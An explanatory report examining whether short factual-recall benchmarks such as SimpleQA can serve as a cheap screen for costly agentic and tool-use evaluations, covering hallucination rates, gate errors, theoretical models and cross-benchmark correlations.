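# Can small factual-recall tests screen language models for tool use and agentic ability?

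## What the two kinds of test measure, and what a gate would do

Training a large language model on huge amounts of text leaves many facts stored in its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. The model can answer questions directly from what it has stored. It can also work as an agent, where surrounding software lets it search the web, query a database or run code, working step by step until the job is finished. Evaluators test direct answering with short factual questions and agentic work with whole tasks, such as fixing a bug or changing a customer's flight.

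Testing agents is slow and expensive. In the November 2026 figures in Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, the top-ranked model costs $4.83 per task on a set of financial-analyst tasks. Short factual questions need only short answers, so some evaluators propose using them as a first filter. They argue that a model that fails basic questions will also fail at using tools and carrying out long tasks.

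### Short questions, answered from storage

A factual-recall test is a set of short questions with one correct answer each. The model answers them closed-book, without search, documents or any other tool. The best-known example is SimpleQA, which the AI developer OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). It has 4,326 questions, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (answer: Michio Sugeno). Human annotators wrote questions whose answers should not change over time. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the team kept only those on which the two agreed. The team still estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

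These questions were selected to be hard. An annotator could keep a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong, and for most of the work all four responses came from versions of GPT-4. The resulting test of obscure facts is awkward for screening out weak models, because their scores cluster near the bottom. In the original results, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, o1-mini and GPT-4o mini all answered between 5% and 9% of the questions correctly. A filter for models that fail easy questions would need either a cutoff within that narrow range or easier questions.

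A second language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a response that names both men and hedges about the second. "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

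The third mark is what separates accuracy from hallucination. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the abstention rate is the share it does not attempt. For the hallucination rate, the usual definition now is the one that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave for a larger recall test of the same kind. Of all the questions a model did not get right, it is the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering partly. SimpleQA has no mark for partial answers, so there the formula is simply

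hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + not attempted).

Two models can have the same accuracy but very different hallucination rates. The clearest case comes from *SimpleQA Verified*, a 1,000-question revision of SimpleQA by Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025). They found that the original had wrong reference answers and many repetitive questions, including 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They removed near-duplicates, rebalanced the topics, gave numerical answers an acceptable range, and dropped questions that all the leading models could answer. On the new set, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both scored 10.2% for accuracy. But GPT-5 Nano attempted 42.2% of the questions and Flash Lite 84.0%, which gives hallucination rates of about 36% and 82%.

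A filter on accuracy would barely distinguish those two models. But a model that abstains when it lacks a fact can still look it up, while one that invents an answer may never call the search engine. The choice of score therefore matters as well as the choice of cut-off. SimpleQA's main score is an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions. GPT-5 Nano gets 14.4 and Flash Lite 11.1, so a cut-off of 12 would admit GPT-5 Nano and exclude Flash Lite.

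A "small" test here has between a few dozen and about a thousand questions. SimpleQA Verified is at the top of that range, and the full SimpleQA is well above it. Larger tests give more precise scores. If a model's true accuracy is 10% and the questions are a random sample, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points on 1,000 questions, 6 on 100 and 8 on 50. Scores also depend on the test settings. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, part of a UK government library of model tests, reports 10.8% for a re-run of GPT-5 Nano, compared with the 10.2% found by Haas and colleagues. It also reports that a tight limit on the length of the model's output lowered its accuracy.

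In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions both alone and inside a more complex request. The two answers often didn't match. For example, a model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked directly but get it wrong in an account of his life. Agents mostly need facts during other tasks, so a recall test may slightly overstate how well they recall facts in practice.

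Scores on SimpleQA Verified became nearly perfect when Haas and colleagues let the models use tools.

### Tool calls, and the tests built on them

A tool call is a structured request by a model to an outside program. For example, if a customer in a simulated shop wants to return a water bottle, the model writes the function name, `return_delivered_order_items`, and fills in the order number, the item number and the payment method for the refund. The harness, the software around the model, runs the function and passes back the result or an error message. The model reads that, adjusts its plan and makes the next call. This loop continues until the model finishes or the harness stops it.

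Hardly anything in that exchange resembles a SimpleQA question. The order number comes from the database, and the return rules come from a policy document. The model has to understand the request, follow the rules carefully, and fill in the form correctly.

The narrowest tests in this family check little more than the form of a function call. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) gives a model a request and a list of available functions. For ordinary calls, the scorer breaks the model's output into its parts and compares them with a reference. Sometimes the right response is to make no call. In one item reproduced in EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the user wants the area of a triangle and the only available function computes body mass index. The current version, V4, dates from July 2025 and has 5,106 items. It adds web search and memory tasks, and these agentic parts make up 40% of the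 overall score. The creators' paper, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, reports that the best models of the time excelled at single-turn calls, but that memory and long-horizon reasoning remained open problems.

τ-bench (tau-bench) covers whole customer-service conversations. In the original version by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the agent deals with a customer played by another language model, and has tools and a written policy to follow. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and its replies contain the required information. Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. It is a harsh measure: an agent that manages a task nine times in ten will manage it eight times running only 43% of the time. GPT-4o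 completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight.

The current version is τ³-bench, which its developer, Sierra, released in March 2026. It corrects many older tasks and adds a banking domain, where the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 internal documents before it can act. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that this domain has 97 tasks. Since the bank is fictional, we can't expect a model to have memorized its policies. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the best model at release succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, and on 40% when given exactly the documents it needed.

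SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a problem description and the code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code to solve the problem. Hidden tests then check that the change works and breaks nothing else. The benchmark was long the standard measure of coding agents, but OpenAI, which created it, stopped reporting scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 hard problems they audited, and every frontier model in the study could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks.

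A model that reproduces a fix from its training data earns credit for recall on a benchmark meant to measure agentic ability. So if recall scores and SWE-bench Verified scores rise together across models, part of the reason may be that both tests measure recall.

OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had suggested. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

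GAIA and BrowseComp test research on the open web. GAIA has 466 questions that people find easy but that require several steps of browsing, reasoning and general tool use. People answered 92% of them correctly at a time when GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15%. Each question has a short final answer, which a program or a second model can compare with the reference. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find and easy to check. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that BrowseComp's creators confirmed that existing models could not solve them, with or without browsing. A later variant, BrowseComp-Plus, separates reasoning from retrieval. BrowseComp and SimpleQA both ask for short answers that a grader can check, but BrowseComp is an agentic test because the model has to search for the answer.

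Evaluators have replaced several of these tests. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis, lists τ³-bench's banking tasks as a legacy test. The company's late-2026 index instead uses tests such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 (66 tasks in a computer's command line) and FrontierCode 2.0 (132 changes to open-source code). Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) still uses 500 BFCL items, but only to check whether hosting companies degrade the models they serve. Anyone claiming that recall predicts "agentic ability" therefore has to specify which of these tests they mean, and which version.

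### The gate and its two errors

A gate is a cheap first test with a cut-off score, and models that score below it do not take the expensive test. A false rejection occurs when the gate stops a model that would have passed the expensive test. A false pass occurs when the gate lets through a model that then fails the expensive test.

A false rejection is worse than a false pass because it goes undetected. After a false pass, the evaluator runs one wasted agentic evaluation and discovers the mistake. But a wrongly rejected model never takes the agentic test, so nobody finds out that it would have done well. An evaluator who judges a gate only by the models that pass it will see every false pass but no false rejections, and may well conclude that the gate's only fault is being too lenient.

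The main premise of the argument for using recall as the gate comes from Jackson and colleagues, who call stored knowledge "a prerequisite for" effective tool use. For example, they say that a model cannot search efficiently if it does not understand the context or the acronyms in a request.

1. An agent has to decide what to look up, how to word the query and whether the result makes sense, and it makes those decisions with stored knowledge.
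2. A model that fails even easy factual questions lacks much of that knowledge. It is also likely to be a small or poorly trained model, with other weaknesses.
3. So a model with very low recall will almost never be an adequate agent.
4. A recall test costs very little next to an agentic one.
5. So testing recall first saves money and loses almost no good agents.

This argument is better than it may look, because it doesn't assume that any agent will ever need to know who won an award in 2010. The second premise also gives two separate reasons for step 3. Missing facts could do harm in themselves, and even if they don't, low recall could still be a symptom of a model that is weak all round. The argument depends most on step 3, especially the words "almost never". Jackson and colleagues themselves suggest that some models with little stored knowledge but a low hallucination rate may be particularly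 suitable for tool use.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that recall predicts agentic ability may mean one of three things. The ranking claim is that models that recall more facts tend to be better agents. The floor claim is that models below some level of recall are almost never adequate agents. The causal claim is that agents fail because they lack the facts on the recall test.

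An example with five invented models shows how the first two differ. In it, an agent counts as adequate if it completes at least 35% of its tasks, and the agentic scores could turn out in two ways.

| Model | Recall | Agentic score, case A | Agentic score, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 55% |
| 2 | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| 3 | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| 5 | 50% | 40% | 75% |

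In case A, the floor claim holds but the ranking claim fails. The one model with very low recall performs very badly, but among the rest, those with higher recall perform worse. The rank correlation (the agreement between the two orderings, from -1 to 1) across all the models is zero, yet a gate at 10% recall would work perfectly. In case B, the rank correlation is 1, but the same gate rejects a good agent. Anyone deciding from the correlation alone would therefore use the gate only in case B, where it does harm.

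Either the causal claim or the floor claim can also be true without the other. Suppose one in ten tasks in a set depends on an obscure fact, and a model with very poor recall fails exactly those tasks. Missing facts cause all of its failures, so the causal claim is true. But the model still completes 90% of the tasks, and a recall gate would have rejected it, so the floor claim is false. Or suppose larger training budgets improve both recall and agentic skill. The ranking and floor claims might then both hold while the causal claim is false, because the weakest model would still fill in the forms wrongly if it were given every fact it lacks.

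A gate needs only the floor claim, that models scoring below a cut-off on the recall test will fail the agentic test. The recall test does not have to rank the models above the cut-off correctly, because the agentic test will do that. A gate can also work without an explanation of why the models below the cut-off fail, but if recall and agentic ability are not causally linked, the floor could disappear once developers train models differently.

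Even if the floor claim is true, the gate may not be useful. If no candidate falls below the floor, the gate is harmless but saves nothing. The claim can also be true only because every model fails the agentic test. In March 2026, for example, every model would have failed a 50% pass mark on τ³-bench's banking tasks, whatever its recall. A floor claim is informative only if some models reach the pass mark.

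## Theoretical reasons to expect a link, and reasons to doubt it

Low recall might accompany poor agentic performance because a model needs the missing facts for the tasks, or only because weak models do poorly at both. The difference matters because a search engine can supply missing facts but not general competence.

### Size and training as common causes

A model with more parameters can store more facts. It also tends to carry out long tasks more reliably, even when the tasks require no stored knowledge. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had the facts in the dictionary and the plan in its instructions, so it could fail only by carrying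 out the steps badly.

The team tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All except the smallest in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, and smaller models generally fell sooner. If an evaluator also gave these models a recall test, the ones with lower recall would probably turn out to be the ones that lasted fewer turns, even though missing facts did not cause the failures.

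Training can weaken this connection. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) found that extra parameters help more with knowledge questions, while extra data helps more with writing code. So a developer who uses a fixed amount of compute to train a small model on a lot of data should get a model that codes better than its recall suggests. Reasoning before answering makes an even bigger difference. In a single-turn version of the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer directly. R1, the version of the same model that reasons first, completed more than 100 steps.

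### What an agent needs to know

Even with a search engine, an agent starts with only the request and its stored facts. Suppose an analyst asks for a company's EBITDA before its last spin-off. If the model lacks the fact that EBITDA is a measure of earnings, or that a spin-off changes what the accounts cover, it will plan the wrong steps and write a poor query. Stored facts can also expose a bad result. A rough date for the French Revolution is enough to cast doubt on a web page that dates it to 1879.

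Agents often miss wrong tool results that look plausible. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks from the Berkeley function-calling benchmark and tampered with one tool result in most trials. The agents treated explicit errors as a problem 91.3% of the time, but plausible wrong values, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%, only 58.8% of the time. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the untampered trials.

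It's much less clear that storing more facts would help an agent notice corrupted values. Many of these values were in simulated records, such as account balances, and an agent can't use general knowledge to work out that an invented account holds $400 and not $300. It has to compare the result with what it has already seen. Kraishan also found that reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than non-reasoning models from the same family, which suggests that habits from training also matter.

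An agent may also need procedural knowledge, which recall tests don't measure. For example, a model could have learned how to investigate a company's accounts without having learned who won an award in 2010. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) compared two kinds of help for models working on reasoning problems: facts, such as definitions, formulas and theorems, and procedures, such as solution plans and ways of checking an answer. Both helped, but procedures helped more across tasks and model families. The problems didn't involve long chains of tool calls, so the result applies to agents only by analogy.

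Memorized answers may also inflate agentic scores on benchmarks other than SWE-bench Verified. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) took away tools that the tasks required, and agents often produced correct outputs anyway. In 91 of 100 such cases checked by hand, the agent had given a final answer without calling any required tool. The paper suggests that the models may have memorized answers from public datasets.

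### How missing facts compound

Suppose a task needs k separate facts, and that missing any one of them ruins it. The model recalls each fact with probability p. When it can't, it looks the fact up, which works with probability s. So it obtains any given fact with probability p + (1 − p)s, and it completes the task with probability

(p + (1 − p)s)^k.

On a task that needs five facts, a model that recalls 40% of facts succeeds about 1% of the time without lookup, and one that recalls 70% succeeds about 17% of the time. If the models can look up the facts they don't recall, and lookup works 95% of the time, their success rates rise to 86% and 93%, so the first model does nearly as well as the second.

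| Facts needed | Lookup success | Task success, recall 40% | Task success, recall 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 1% | 17% |
| 5 | 50% | 17% | 44% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 93% |
| 20 | 95% | 54% | 74% |

The last row shows that the gap widens again on longer tasks. The model misses a fact only if recall and lookup both fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − s). Raising recall from 40% to 70% halves that probability, however good the lookup is. Sinha and colleagues give a formula for how many steps a model can take before its success rate drops below a chosen level. With 95% lookup and a success rate of at least 50%, a model with 40% recall can handle tasks that need up to 22 facts, and a model with 70% recall can handle up to 45. This gives some support to the ranking claim for long tasks, even with good search.

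It gives the floor claim much less support. A model that recalls nothing obtains each fact with probability s, so with 95% lookup it still completes 77% of five-fact tasks, yet a recall gate would reject it. Better lookup can also more than make up for weaker recall. The 40% model with 95% lookup succeeds almost twice as often as the 70% model with 50% lookup. For the floor claim to hold, models with very low recall must also be bad at looking things up. Jackson and colleagues mean this when they call stored knowledge a prerequisite for tool use, but it needs evidence of its own.

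The formula assumes that each fact is an independent draw with the same probability. Real tasks break this assumption in several ways, some of which make the formula's result too high and others too low.

A model that knows one fact about a topic, such as Bolivian mining law, probably knows several others, so the formula underestimates average success. In the extreme case, where a model knows either all five facts or none, the 40% model succeeds on 40% of tasks without lookup, rather than 1%.

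Recall and lookup can also fail on the same facts. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes searches for obscure historical facts that returned nothing useful, and those are also the facts a model is least likely to have stored. A lookup rate measured on ordinary facts would then be too high for the facts the agent has to look up. The paper also describes a case in which a search returned a wrong identifier, and the system used it instead of the correct value the model had stored. The formula omits this kind of error because it counts every recalled fact as safe.

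Mistakes also make later mistakes more likely. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a model's record of earlier turns, its accuracy on later turns fell, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the effect. However, an agent that corrects its mistakes can still complete a task after an error that would mean failure under the formula.

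The most important assumption for a gate is that the model looks up whatever it doesn't know. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, attributes weaker results on open-ended research questions to a tendency to rely on stored knowledge instead of searching extensively. Suppose a model guesses wrongly on half of the facts it lacks and searches only for the rest. If 95% of lookups succeed, the model that recalls 40% of facts drops from 86% to 15% success on five-fact tasks, and the one that recalls 70% drops from 93% to 42%. Recall then matters a great deal again, and so does the hallucination rate.

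### Looking facts up instead of storing them

In principle, lookup can make up for almost everything a model hasn't stored. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's size limits how many facts it can store, but not how many it can look up. In the paper's setting, a fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany).

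The first theorem rests on counting. If a model has P parameters of b bits each, there are at most 2^(bP) different versions of it. Every possible set of facts needs a different version, because a single version can't give two different answers to the same question. So there must be at least as many versions as possible sets of facts. Taking logarithms gives

P ≥ c × (number of facts),

where c is the average number of bits needed to specify a value, divided by b. The number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

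In the team's test data, each invented person has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, so specifying one person takes about 31 bits. Houliston and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that language models store about 2 bits per parameter in practice. At that rate, each person takes up about 16 parameters, and a million people about 16 million. When the team added a pattern by giving members of the same family the same birthplace, address and occupation, models needed fewer parameters to learn the data.

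The second theorem shows that a single transformer, the standard design for language models, can answer perfectly for any set of facts about the same attributes if it has access to a database. The transformer needs at most eight layers. Its number of parameters grows at most with the square of the number of attributes and doesn't depend on the number of people.

The proof works by describing such a model. The model identifies the attribute from the fixed wording of the question ("Where was ... born?"), writes the matching opening of a database query, and copies the name from the question into the query. When the database returns "Germany", the model copies that into its answer, so it needs no stored information about Thierry de Sienne.

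A theorem about what is possible doesn't show that training will achieve it, so the team also trained small transformers from scratch, with between about 2,000 and 600,000 parameters. Models that had to memorize needed roughly eight more parameters for each extra fact to reach 95% recall. For models with a database, the number of parameters needed levelled off at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, these models tended to memorize them even though they could have looked them up, and they did very badly on databases they hadn't seen. With more, they learned the general rule for writing queries, which also worked on new databases.

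Houliston and colleagues then fine-tuned existing models, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, on up to 50,000 invented facts. Memorizing the facts lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and the smaller models' scores fell most. Learning to query the database took fewer than 20 training steps and left HellaSwag scores almost unchanged. HellaSwag doesn't test agentic skills, but if the same damage extends to them, a developer who fine-tuned a small model to pass a recall test could make it a worse agent.

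This is strong evidence against the idea that a model must store many facts before it can use a tool. In terms of the compounding formula, the theorem describes a model with perfect lookup, for which recall makes no difference. But in Houliston and colleagues' setting, the question contains both the name and the attribute in fixed wording, and the database always holds the right entry. An agent investigating a company has to work out which facts it needs, what to call them and which of several conflicting pages to believe. Jackson and colleagues expect stored knowledge to help with these steps, which the theorem does not cover.

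### Facts and skills in one parameter budget

Recall and tool use may draw on different parts of a model. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, divides a model's parameters into three shares. The factual share stores particular names, dates and attributes. The procedural share holds skills such as reasoning, following instructions and using tools, and the linguistic share holds grammar and vocabulary. Better training can fit the same skills into fewer parameters, but it can't compress a fact such as the year an obscure bridge opened, because nothing else stored in the model implies that year.

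Li tested this by writing 1,400 questions, ranging from well-known facts to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists, and comparing 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Small models have improved quickly on many benchmarks, and an earlier analysis, the Densing Law, estimated that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If that applied to facts, recall at a fixed model size should rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Larger models recalled more, but at a fixed size recall rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

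Scores on other benchmarks fit the same pattern. For models of a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month. SimpleQA scores rose by 0.03 points a month, though that estimate is based on only ten models.

Li's paper deserves some caution. Li says an AI agent and a coding assistant produced the first version's text, code and data in about four days, without any review. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, re-analysed that version and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or wrong, and that the code didn't score models the way the paper described. Correcting these problems cut the estimated size of the largest closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method couldn't reliably estimate those sizes, and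 revised the scoring and the question set. But the flat trend in recall held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC tried, including comparisons within a single developer's models.

There is good evidence that recall and reasoning scores have diverged among models of the same size. That evidence doesn't extend to the three shares, which Li never located in any model's weights. The study also included no tests of tool use, which Li only assumed belongs to the procedural share.

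Work on model weights partly supports the division. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, ranked components of a model's weights by how much changing them affected its performance on ordinary text. They then removed the components with the least effect, which were also the ones most involved in reciting memorized passages. The edited model became worse at answering factual questions from memory, but it could still find facts in a text it was given, and its logical reasoning held up. An agent reading search results needs both of the abilities that the model kept.

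But arithmetic also deteriorated, and it looks like a skill in Li's scheme. The division may therefore be between narrow, specialized mechanisms and general ones, with facts and arithmetic in the same group. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also argues against sharp categories, because most tasks need both recall and reasoning, and places tasks along a continuum instead. The three separate shares are best treated as a simplification that gets one important trend right.

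That trend is a problem for a gate built on obscure facts. If agentic skill has improved as reasoning scores have, this year's small models are better agents than last year's but recall no more. A cut-off set using last year's models would keep rejecting small models, and more of those rejections would be wrong with every release. Such a gate also mostly filters by model size. Developers of open models publish parameter counts, so an evaluator could reject the small ones without running the test.

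Li's easiest group consists of questions that a model with half a billion parameters could answer, and Li describes it as roughly a check on whether something is a real language model at all. A screen built from such questions should wrongly reject few models, but it would also rule out few that anyone was seriously considering.

### What a wrong answer shows

Theorems about storage limits concern the facts a model holds in its parameters. A recall test measures the facts it produces when asked, and a model can fail to produce a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each and collected more than 4 million responses from 13 models.

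To test whether the model had stored a fact, Calderon and colleagues gave it the passage just before the fact in the original article, typically about 100 words, and had it complete the next sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable responses on either task were correct. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, all of which the model had to pass. For the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, two questions would ask where the band first played, and two would ask which band first played there.

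The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered directly, and 11–12% when they could reason first. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning first helped models trained to reason recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. It rarely helped with facts the models hadn't stored.

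The size of this gap depends partly on the definitions. A fact counted as stored with one success out of two, but as recalled only with four out of four. A model that answered each question correctly 92% of the time, independently of the others, would fail to recall 28% of the facts. Reverse questions also make the test harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. A test that asks each question once, as SimpleQA does, would show a smaller gap between storage and recall.

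But the definitions don't explain why recall was so much worse for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages, but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Recall tests like SimpleQA deliberately ask about obscure facts, so when a strong model answers wrongly, it may well have stored the fact but failed to recall it.

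The weak models that a gate is meant to catch are more likely to lack the facts altogether. The smallest model in the study, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, had not encoded 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion version. Failures of access made up a larger share of the larger model's errors. So a very low score probably means that most of the facts are missing, while a middling score could reflect either missing facts or failures to access them. Wikipedia is also a favourable source of facts, since most developers train on it. The best models still fail most of the time on Li's hardest questions, which are about much rarer facts.

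Language models may not keep facts in a single store that they use for every task. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model throughout its training on the same facts in six formats, such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the model had a single store, a fact it could produce in one format should have been available in any other format it had already learned to handle. The fact wasn't available in 47.9% of the cases they could test. In other models, they found small sets of components whose removal damaged recall of a fact in one format but left recall of the same fact largely intact in the others.

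An agent has to recall facts in the middle of a task, surrounded by documents and tool results. This context might help, as the Wikipedia passages did for Calderon and colleagues. It might also interfere, since Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that models that know a fact sometimes fail to give it when it is part of a larger request. A bare question could therefore understate or overstate what an agent can recall during a task.

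Some of the variation comes from the evaluator's choices. Li compared 30 models with and without thinking, and the effect on recall ranged from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 17. A cut-off such as 50% therefore has a clear meaning only if the evaluator reports which mode the model ran in. The sensible choice is the mode the agent will use.

Scores also depend on how readily a model guesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 72.6% of Li's questions correctly, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 answered 51.1%. On one set of obscure questions, the newer model declined to answer 85% of the time and the older one 15%. Li can't tell from the outside how many of those facts Sonnet 4 retains. A 60% cutoff would have rejected Sonnet 4 whether it lacked the facts or only declined to give them.

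## Correlations between benchmarks across many models

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and this pattern is the main statistical support for the ranking claim. If maths scores predict coding scores, it would be surprising if recall scores were unrelated to agentic scores. But most studies of the pattern leave out recall tests, and some of the correlation they find comes from comparing old models with new ones, or small models with large ones.

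### A worked example with five models

*EffGen* (2026), a paper about a harness for small models, reports SimpleQA and GAIA scores for five Qwen2.5 models. In the table below, the models answered SimpleQA on their own and attempted GAIA with EffGen's tools. Rank 1 is the lowest score and rank 5 is the highest.

| Parameters | SimpleQA, no tools | GAIA, with tools | SimpleQA rank | GAIA rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
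| 1.5 billion | 4% | 9.4% | 2 | 1 |
| 3 billion | 2% | 15.6% | 1 | 2 |
| 7 billion | 6% | 21.9% | 3 | 4 |
| 14 billion | 8% | 18.8% | 4 | 3 |
| 32 billion | 14% | 28.1% | 5 | 5 |

If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Four of the models have a difference of 1, so the sum is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

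Five models are too few for this correlation to establish much. Of the 120 possible orderings of five models, 8 would give a correlation of at least 0.8, so two unrelated tests would agree this well about 7% of the time. The steps between scores also suggest that the tests used 50 SimpleQA questions and 32 GAIA tasks. If so, each disagreement between the two rankings depends on a single question or task. The correlation also varies with the harness. The paper gives GAIA scores for four harnesses and for the models alone, and the correlation with SimpleQA ranges from 0.67 to 0.97 across these five sets.

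Principal component analysis looks for a few combined scores that capture most of the differences between models. With two tests there are two components, and using ranks keeps the arithmetic simple. The first component is the sum of a model's ranks (here 3, 3, 7, 7 and 10), which measures how good the model is overall. The second is the difference between the ranks, which measures whether the model is better at recall or at agentic work. The first component's share of the variance is (1 + r)/2, or 90% here, where r is the correlation between the two tests.

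For p tests that all correlate with each other at r, the share becomes

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p.

If p tests are unrelated, one component still explains 1/p of the variance, which is 50% for two tests and 10% for ten. Reporting that one component explains half the variance therefore means little without the number of tests.

The worst errors from screening by recall occur on models that rank very differently on recall and agentic ability. A model with poor recall that is a good agent may look average on the first component, and the mismatch appears only on the second.

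### Epoch AI's correlation matrix

The research group Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 15 benchmarks in its database, requiring at least five shared models for every pair. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. (Epoch's write-up swaps these figures in one paragraph, but Epoch AI's newsletter gives them in this order.)

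So a benchmark on a different subject ranks models almost as well as one on the same subject. This is good evidence for screening with small tests in general. If the subject makes so little difference, a recall test might rank models fairly well on agentic tasks, even though those tasks look nothing like recall.

Even then, a recall gate would make a noticeable number of mistakes. Suppose recall and agentic scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 and both followed a bell curve. If the gate rejected the fifth of models with the lowest recall scores, about one in ten of the rejected models would be in the top half on the agentic test.

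Epoch's categories don't separate out recall or agentic work, so neither median measures the correlation between the two. Epoch also warns that its correlations rest on few observations and depend heavily on the range of release dates. Models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Epoch's scores on METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), while its Fiction.liveBench scores only cover models released since December 2024.

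This effect can be large. Suppose five models from 2023 and five from 2026 take two tests, and every newer model beats every older one on both. Even if the two rankings within each group are unrelated, the correlation across all ten models is 0.76, which is above Epoch's median. An evaluator choosing among the 2026 models still couldn't use their ranking on one test to predict their ranking on the other.

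Correlations seem to be lower among recent models. *AgentVQA* (2026) introduced a benchmark of visual tasks for agents and compared its rankings of recent models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, with those from three general benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (questions about images), 0.59 with GPQA Diamond and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro (reading charts). AgentVQA's spatial planning section correlated more strongly with an interactive agentic benchmark, at 0.895 across 12 models. Part of this gap may be noise, because the comparisons with general benchmarks used samples of only 150 to 250 questions. *APTBench* (2025) also found that general benchmarks predict agent performance poorly.

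### The general factor

Factor analysis is similar to principal component analysis but allows each test to have some variation of its own. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied it to Artificial Analysis scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single general factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

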